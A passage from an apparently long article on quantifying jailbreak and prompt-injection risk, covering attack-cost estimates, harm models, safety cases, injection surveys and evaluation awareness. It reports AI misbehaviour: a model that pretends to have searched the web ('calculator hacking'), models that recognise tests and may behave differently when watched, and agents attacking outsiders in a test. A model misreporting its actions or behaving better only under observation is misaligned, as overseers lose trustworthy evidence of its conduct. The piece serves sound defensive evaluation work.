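The correction for near-copies is debatable. Timm and colleagues raise the estimated price when the successful combinations resemble each other, arguing that ten variations on one idea expose a model less than ten different ideas do. But an attacker who draws combinations at random will find the first success just as soon either way, because each variation still works. The similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to stop all ten variations with a single fix.

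The dollar amounts depend heavily on such choices. When Timm and colleagues varied the size of the screen from three requests to 30, Gemini's median cost across the five fields ranged from $285 to $979 and Grok's from $122 to $323, with Grok cheaper at every setting.

Comparisons between fields are less reliable. Cyber was Grok's weakest field by average spending, at $24 per jailbreak, but it was the most expensive of the four fields in which Grok failed when measured by the estimated cost of a single jailbreak. A developer could reasonably conclude from these figures that Grok needs better safeguards, but not which field to fix first.

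These prices cover only queries to the model. They leave out the work of building the toolkit, the cost of opening new accounts when a provider closes old ones, and the skill needed to recognise a correct answer. FAR.AI therefore describes its figures as a measure of how hard an attack is to find, not as a market price.

### A price when the search finds nothing

If none of the combinations worked, the formula would divide by zero. Timm and colleagues therefore use the rule of three and calculate the cost as if about three had worked. This gives a lower bound of $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every field and for the other two models in biology.

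This bound is probably too high for an attacker who screens first. It is the same with and without the screen, but an attacker who discards a combination after eight attempts spends far less than one who always makes 103. If $14,200 is right without the screen and almost no combinations pass the screen, the formula gives about $1,100 with it (14,200 × 8/103). That is still 11 times Grok's lowest price, but the announcement's gap of more than a hundredfold depends on the $14,200 figure. The bound is also the same for all four models, although the formula is supposed to use each model's own price per attempt.

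Even a correct bound would apply to the average cost of finding a jailbreak, not to each attacker's cost. Someone who spends a tenth of the average has roughly a 10% chance of finding one, so if ten people each spend that much, at least one will probably succeed.

### Counting computing instead of dollars

A provider can change its prices overnight, which would change the dollar cost of an attack without making the model any safer. Ehghaghi and colleagues avoid this problem by counting the arithmetic operations an attack needs. A model with *N* parameters that processes *L* tokens uses about:

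operations = 2 × *N* × *L*

Evaluators can measure the computing an attack uses by adding up the operations run by the target, the judge and any model that helps write the attack. They can then plot the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded against the average computing used so far. One summary of this curve is the amount of computing at which the attack has succeeded on half the requests.

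The researchers tested ten small open models with three kinds of attack. One puts the request into ready-made templates, another has a model rewrite it after each failure, and the third is gradient-based, so it relies on the target's internal calculations. Each attack had at most ten steps. Some of the results, in trillions of operations needed to reach 50% success:

| Target | Templates | Rewriting | Internal calculations |
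|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 21.2 | 31.3 | Not reached |
| The same, with extra safety training | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

On the 7-billion-parameter model, the attack based on internal calculations used almost 18 times as much computing as the templates to reach a 50% success rate. It also succeeded less often after ten steps (73% compared with 94%). An attacker who cares about cost would choose the templates, so deterrence depends on the cost of the cheapest effective attack. Extra safety training on Qwen3 raised the cost of the template attack by only 16%, and it increased the success rate of the most expensive attack from 36% to 67%.

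In the table, the attack based on internal calculations costs 20 times as much against the larger Qwen2.5 model as against the smaller one. Most of that increase comes from size, because the larger model has 14 times as many parameters and each step therefore needs about 14 times as much computing. Only the remaining factor of about 1.4 suggests that the model itself resisted better, so the table is not good evidence that larger models are much safer.

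More training didn't always increase the computation an attack needed. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an open model, after each stage of its training. A template attack needed 52.4 trillion operations after the stage in which the model learned from example answers, but only 25.7 trillion after the final stage. A developer who tested only the final model wouldn't know that an earlier version had been harder to break.

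These costs are all small in absolute terms. Running the most expensive attack on 200 requests took between three and ten hours on one graphics chip, or one to three minutes per request. A 20-fold increase would be easy to measure but wouldn't deter anyone who can rent a chip for an afternoon. The calculation also leaves out the work of inventing the templates, which other people had already done.

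### Attacks missing from the estimate

FAR.AI's search excluded adaptive attacks because running a separate search against each model for so many combinations and requests would have been too expensive. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stall. The omission therefore matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that look best on the leaderboard.

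There is already evidence that the leaderboard's search misses attacks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for that model or for GPT-5.5, which AISI's experts had broken in six hours. At an assumed $200 an hour, those six hours would have cost $1,200. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI's test, so the attack may no longer have worked when FAR.AI ran its search.

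An estimate of the time or money an attacker needs holds only for the methods the testers tried, so estimates based on human effort can miss attacks too. In February 2026, AISI reported that an automated search had beaten a defence against which human red teamers had managed only one fully successful attack in more than 3,700 hours.

It also holds only for the version they tested. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal biology jailbreaks among the expert's combinations fell from ten to zero, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance decline while preparing GPT-6.2 and adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. A developer who updates the invented assistant every month would need to repeat the search just as often, which is much easier with an automated search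 at a few thousand dollars a time than with experts hired for each release.

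## From test results to an estimate of risk

A developer who knows an attack's success rate and price still doesn't know how much harm to expect. That also depends on how often people attack and how much each success costs the victim. Types of attack differ in all these respects, so the developer has to estimate the harm from each type and add up the results:

expected harm = sum over attack types of (attacks per month × success rate × harm per success)

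### One filter and two kinds of attack

Suppose strangers attack users of the invented email assistant 1,000 times a month. In 950 cases the attacker copies a known attack, and in the other 50 the attacker writes one to beat this assistant. The filter works much better against the known attacks:

| | Attacks a month | Success rate, filter off | Success rate, filter on | Successes, filter off | Successes, filter on |
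|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 950 | 40% | 6% | 380 | 57 |
| Adaptive | 50 | 80% | 60% | 40 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 42% | 8.7% | 420 | 87 |

The filter cuts the number of successful attacks by 79%. If every success did the same harm, expected harm would also fall by 79%. But people who write their own attacks probably choose more valuable targets. If a known attack costs the victim $100 and an adaptive one $1,000, the monthly harm is:

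filter off: 380 × $100 + 40 × $1,000 = $78,000

filter on: 57 × $100 + 30 × $1,000 = $35,700

Expected harm falls by only 54%. With the filter on, adaptive attacks make up 5% of attempts but cause 84% of the harm.

The 54% is a weighted average. The filter prevents 85% of the harm from known attacks and 25% of the harm from adaptive ones, and the weights are each type's share of the harm before the filter (49% and 51%). Red teaming can measure the 85% and the 25%, but the weights also depend on how often each type of attack occurs and how much harm a success does, which red teaming doesn't measure. The table shows how the result changes when one input changes and the rest stay the same:

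| Input | Original value | Values tried | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of an adaptive success, relative to a known one | 10 times | Equal / 100 times | 79% / 30% |
| Adaptive attacks per 1,000 | 50 | 10 / 200 | 75% / 35% |
| Success rate of adaptive attacks, filter on | 60% | 30% / 80% | 73% / 41% |
| Success rate of known attacks, filter on | 6% | 3% / 12% | 58% / 47% |

The estimate here depends most on the relative harm of an adaptive success, followed by the number of adaptive attacks. These two inputs have wider ranges because a developer is likely to know less about them. A test with a few hundred attacks can estimate the success rate of known attacks to well within a factor of two, but the developer's guess about relative harm could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

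The total number of attacks doesn't affect the percentage, but it affects whether the filter is worth its price. If the filter costs $20,000 a month, it pays for itself at 1,000 attacks a month, where it prevents $42,300 of harm. At 400 attacks with the same mix, it prevents about $17,000 of harm, which is less than it costs.

The calculation also assumes that attackers don't react to the filter. If just 72 of the 950 people who copy known attacks (under 8%) started writing their own, and did as much harm as the existing adaptive attackers, expected harm would return to $78,000, cancelling the filter's whole benefit. Most of the 950 probably lack the skill or the valuable targets to do this.

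Finally, somebody may catch a successful attack before it does harm, so the developer can multiply each term by the share of successes that nobody catches. Suppose a review of outgoing mail stops half of the thefts by known attacks and a tenth of those by adaptive ones. Expected harm is then $55,000 without the filter and $29,850 with it. The filter now prevents only about $25,000 of harm, because the review would have stopped some of the same thefts. A developer who measured each defence alone and added the savings would overstate their combined effect.

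### Experts disagree most about the numbers that tests don't measure

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents models of this kind for nine types of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The researchers estimated these factors for a world with little or no AI, then estimated how much AI would change them.

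Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one scenario, discussed their disagreements and revised their estimates. They disagreed much more about quantities (attackers, attempts and damage) than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed one and the number of attackers can. Red teaming measures an attack's chance of success, so even a perfect test wouldn't settle the larger disagreements, which are about quantities.

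Data on the other factors are scarce. Attackers rarely publish their failures, and victims often keep attacks secret to protect their reputations, or never notice them. Murray and colleagues also asked language models to act as experts. The models' probability estimates were close to the human ones, but the models usually predicted smaller increases in the quantities and were more confident. In two scenarios, their estimates implied that current AI reduces risk. This was partly because the models had replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow ones, which lowered the average.

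Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, which seems right. The models are still useful because they let two experts who disagree about the total see which factor they disagree about.

### A safety case for misuse safeguards

For jailbreaks, the most detailed published attempt to get from red teaming to risk is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote one for a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. They followed the five steps in UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which the institute published in February 2025:

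| Step in the principles | What the hypothetical developer does | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|
| State what the safeguards must achieve, and against whom | Sets a limit on expected harm from novices with less than $30,000 | The assistant adds no serious risk through more capable attackers |
| List the safeguards | Combines refusals, identity checks, classifiers, bans, a jailbreak bounty and daily repairs | The tested safeguards are no stronger than the ones in use |
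| Gather evidence that they suffice | Measures how long red teamers take to get round them, and converts the delay into risk | The red teamers are at least as capable as real attackers, and their requests resemble real ones |
| Plan regular reassessment | Keeps the red team working after release, and corrects problems within a month | Risk rises slowly enough to leave a month for the correction |
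| Decide whether the evidence and the plan suffice | Writes out the argument with the evidence for each claim | The experts' guesses err on the side of caution |

In the third step, threat experts write a set of harmful requests and each red teamer tries to get them answered. This produces a curve for each person showing how many requests were fulfilled after a given number of hours. The developer doesn't ban red teamers during this test, because bans would interrupt the work. Instead, it adds time to their totals, based on a separate test of how long it takes to get a new account. The red teamers earn large sums for succeeding and own no shares in the company, so they have no reason to go easy on it.

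An "uplift model" then converts the delay into risk. If *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* the damage per success, *f*(*t*) the distribution of how long people are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*, then:

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The developer calculates this risk for a world without the assistant and for a world with the guarded assistant. The difference is the harm the assistant adds. (The published formula for the world without the assistant uses the success probability for the unguarded assistant, apparently by mistake.) To get *p*(*t*) for the guarded assistant, the model assumes that people make the same requests as they would to an unguarded one but take longer over them. With *Q* requests a day and *E*(*r*) days spent getting round the safeguards for *r* requests:

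*p*_guarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unguarded(*r*/*Q*)

Suppose 100 people a year each spend 60 days on an attempt. Without the assistant, 1% of them succeed, and with an unguarded assistant, 10% do. Safeguards double the time each request takes, so people get as far in 60 days as they would in 30 with the unguarded assistant, which gives them a 4% chance of success. The assistant therefore adds nine successes a year without safeguards and three with them. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak that removes the delay, the figure goes back to nine.

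The model makes six simplifying assumptions. Clymer and colleagues accept that some are false but think a developer can choose cautious versions of all six. One is that attempts are independent, which is false if people share jailbreaks. Another is that the number of attempts per year is fixed, although news of a working jailbreak might attract more people. A third is that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, which would be wrong if its advice also made each success more destructive. The number of attempts and people's willingness to spend time on them are probably the least certain inputs, because both rest on expert judgement about people who avoid being studied.

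Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month limit arbitrarily, then checked that it was short enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With the example settings, risk takes three months to pass the risk limit because novices need a long time to complete an attempt. A month is therefore soon enough for the developer to repair the safeguards or, failing that, restrict access. This argument doesn't apply to the email assistant, because a malicious email can steal a file in seconds. If the filter failed completely, a month's delay would cost users another $42,300. Clymer and colleagues leave fast-moving harms as an open problem.

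They also call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Even so, using it requires the developer to write down guesses that would otherwise stay hidden. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this approach as one option among several. A developer could instead argue that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous even without safeguards, or that society has become better able to withstand the harm.

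### Counting attacks on systems in use

Records from systems in use can replace some of these guesses. For prompt injection, the best public data on frequency come from searches of the web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Checking the matches confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

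Most of these injections had purposes other than theft. Site owners had placed about 81% of them on their own sites, often to keep AI systems from using the content or to detect automated visitors. The most common template in the full dataset, which also drew on two other sources, is an instruction to return random numbers. A developer who counted every injection as an attack would therefore overestimate how common theft is. But a search for known phrases misses attacks with new wording, so it undercounts the adaptive attacks that caused most of the harm in the invented example.

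Khodayari and colleagues also estimated how often the injections work by running 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages. Smaller models complied up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, compliance was between 0.2% and 1.1%. These rates are far below those of the adaptive attacks in earlier tests, as one would expect of text not written to beat a particular model.

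Google searched several versions of the same archive and reported in April 2026 that the malicious category had grown by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It found few attempts to steal data, and most of the malicious examples looked like experiments or pranks. Google didn't publish the case counts, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The archive also leaves out most social media.

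Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tools. Forcepoint also pointed out that the impact of an attack grows with the AI's privileges. Frequency data from a product that only summarises pages therefore can't show the risk of one that can send money.

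None of these searches covers private email, which is the invented assistant's main weakness. A provider with a similar product could count attacks in its own logs. Gavish (2026) writes about such a product in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* and says that prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". A count from last spring may therefore be of little use in predicting next month's attacks.

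### Bounties, logs and false alarms

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report weaknesses, so it can reveal attacks the developer's own team missed. In a bounty for the prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic challenged people to use a single jailbreak to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that bounty work on the first generation produced one universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues report that in more than 1,700 hours of red teaming on the next generation, no attack got the model to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would.

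These hours are useful evidence of how hard a jailbreak is to find, but not of how many people already have one, because someone who finds a jailbreak can sell it or keep it. The hypothetical developer in the safety case therefore also buys jailbreaks on black markets when a novice could afford them.

Counts of vulnerabilities should also be read against the number of attempts. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that AISI's agent red teaming with Gray Swan identified 62,000 vulnerabilities. That competition involved 1.8 million attempts, which makes the count sound less alarming, but neither number measures how often criminals attack agents.

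A developer can use its logs to count exactly how many requests a defence refuses. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, refuse 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Some of these refusals may be correct, so people need to review a sample to find the false-alarm rate. Missed attacks are much harder to estimate, because a successful attack that no system flagged looks like any other conversation in the log.

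### A forecast that OpenAI checked after release

Developers can check whether a test predicts real use by publishing a forecast and comparing it with what happens. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A grading model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden content or deceiving the user. After release, the researchers measured the same kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations.

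When the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before, was right 54% of the time. This suggests that difficult prompts can be a poor guide to whether a model will misbehave more or less in ordinary use. However, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, because many rates had barely changed.

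The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. A red team that tests an agent with simulated tools could make the same kind of error.

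Replaying real traffic is less suitable for rare attacks. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Old conversations also don't contain the attacks that people will invent for the new model. Replaying them can improve the estimate for known attacks, but the developer still needs adaptive red teaming for the rest.

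### Attacks that the records miss

A developer can estimate how many successful attacks go unnoticed by staging some of its own. Suppose the invented assistant's developer carries out 40 successful thefts of dummy files from test accounts, without telling the people who monitor the system, and they detect 30. If they also detect 60 real thefts that month, the estimated total is:

60 / (30/40) = 80 thefts

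The 30 detections are subject to chance, so the total could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 100. The estimate also assumes that real thefts are as easy to detect as staged ones. If adaptive attackers know how to avoid the monitoring, their thefts will be missing from both the count and the correction. In July 2026, even AISI took three days to notice that agents in its own test were attacking outsiders.

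Attackers may also switch to a weaker system. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) defines "misuse uplift" as the extra success an attacker gets from a strong, guarded model compared with a weaker model that complies with harmful requests. Suppose a jailbroken strong model completes 50% of a set of harmful tasks and an unguarded weak one completes 30%. If a new defence cuts the strong model's rate to 10%, that rate has fallen by 80%, but attackers can use the weak model and still complete 30% of the tasks, so their success has fallen by only 40%. Even a perfect defence on the strong model couldn't reduce their success further while the weak model remained available.

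A prompt injection attacker can't choose which assistant a particular victim uses, but one who sends the same email to thousands of strangers can switch to targeting another company's customers. The first company's records will then correctly show that its risk has fallen, though the public may be no safer. A report of reduced risk should therefore state whose risk has fallen.

### Models that recognise a test

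The safety case also assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues supported this assumption partly by arguing that language models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. That argument has weakened as models have got better at recognising tests.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell tests from real use in 746 records of conversations and agent runs, of which 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three large developers scored highest in its family. These scores measure how well models can recognise tests when asked, but models may not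 consider whether they are being tested unless prompted.

Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Recognising a test is usually called *evaluation awareness*, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites AISI's results for two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested unprompted 11.0% of the time, while Opus 4.6 did so only 2.3% of the time. A team that searches its logs for such remarks could therefore wrongly conclude that Opus 4.6 was the less aware of the two.

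A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure. In earlier experiments, raising or lowering models' awareness of being tested changed their behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Some models may behave better because they think they are being watched, while others may behave worse because they think a simulated theft harms nobody.

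As an invented example, suppose the email assistant obeys a malicious message 2% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time otherwise. It suspects a test in 80% of test runs but in only 5% of real ones:

rate in the test = 0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 10% = 3.6%

rate in real use = 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.6%

The test understates the success rate by almost two-thirds. A larger sample wouldn't help, because every run has the same bias. The problem is most serious for defences that depend on the model's judgement, such as training it to refuse. A filter that searches for fixed phrases works the same way whether or not the model treats the prompt as a test.

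If a model suspects it is being tested, the solution depends on what made it suspicious. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates cues in the task from cues in the environment. A request to send every contract to a stranger may look like a test even in a real inbox. If so, the model will be equally suspicious in the test and in real use, and the test result can still be a fair guide to how it will behave. An address book full of made-up names exists only in the test, so the team should replace it with a more realistic one.

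Williams and colleagues found that replaying real conversations makes tests harder for a model to recognise. A model asked to identify tests labelled at least 98.9% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was close to the rate for real ones. A red team could do something similar by inserting its attacks into copies of real mailboxes, with the owners' consent, although the attacks themselves might still reveal the test.

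### NIST on what testing can't do

In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues think adversarial testing can close off many routes of attack and make the remaining ones too difficult for some attackers. But most defences have no mathematical guarantee, and there are theoretical reasons to expect that some attacks will always work. They cite a result that if a model has any chance of behaving in an undesired way, some prompt can trigger that behaviour. Organisations that trust a model with high-stakes work may therefore need other protections as well as testing.

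For prompt injection, they suggest that designers assume some attacks will succeed if a model reads untrusted material. To limit what a hijacked model can do, a designer can divide the work among several models with different permissions, or let the model reach untrusted data only through a narrow interface.

Suppose the assistant in the invented example must ask the user before it sends a file to a new address, and this approval step prevents 80% of the harm from both kinds of attack. On its own, the step reduces expected harm from $78,000 a month to $15,600, less than half of what remains with the filter alone. Using both protections reduces it to $7,140. The 80% reduction applies whatever the share of adaptive attacks, because the step works equally well against both kinds. In practice, some users will approve requests without reading them, so the developer should test the step with real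 people.

Whether $7,140 a month is acceptable depends on the application, so NIST's taxonomy sets no limit on tolerable risk. A company whose assistant has a million users might accept this loss if it can refund them, but a law firm with 20 users might not, since it could lose a client over a single leaked contract.

### What a defender should report

A claim that a defence "reduces risk by 79%" is impossible to check without the figures behind it. To let others repeat the calculation, the defender should report:

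- **The system:** the model version, its tools and permissions, the defence and its settings, and any other protections that were running.
- **Success rates by type of attack:** the results with and without the defence, the number of attempts and goals, and the uncertainty in each rate.
- **The attackers:** their skill, what they knew about the defence, the time and money they spent, and whether they were still finding better attacks at the end.
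- **The judge:** the rule for counting a success, and the judge's error rates with and without the defence.
- **Frequency:** the assumed number of attacks of each type, and whether it comes from logs, incident reports or expert judgement.
- **Harm:** the assumed cost of each type of success, who bears it, and how much of it other protections prevent.
- **Detection:** how many staged attacks the monitoring caught, and how closely they resembled real ones.
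- **Costs:** false alarms on real traffic, lost utility, delay and computing.
- **Test recognition:** how often the model can tell the test from real use, and any evidence that this changes its behaviour.
- **The range of results:** the reduction in harm under optimistic and pessimistic inputs, as well as the best guess.
- **Reassessment:** the date of the test, the plan for repeating it, and the level of risk at which the developer would restrict the system.

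Some of these details could help attackers or reveal commercial secrets. UK AISI suggests that developers show their full justification to outside reviewers and consider publishing a version without the sensitive parts. If the invented assistant's developer could publish only one result, it should publish separate success rates for known and adaptive attacks instead of the 79%. A bank and a small business could then each combine those rates with their own estimates of frequency and harm.
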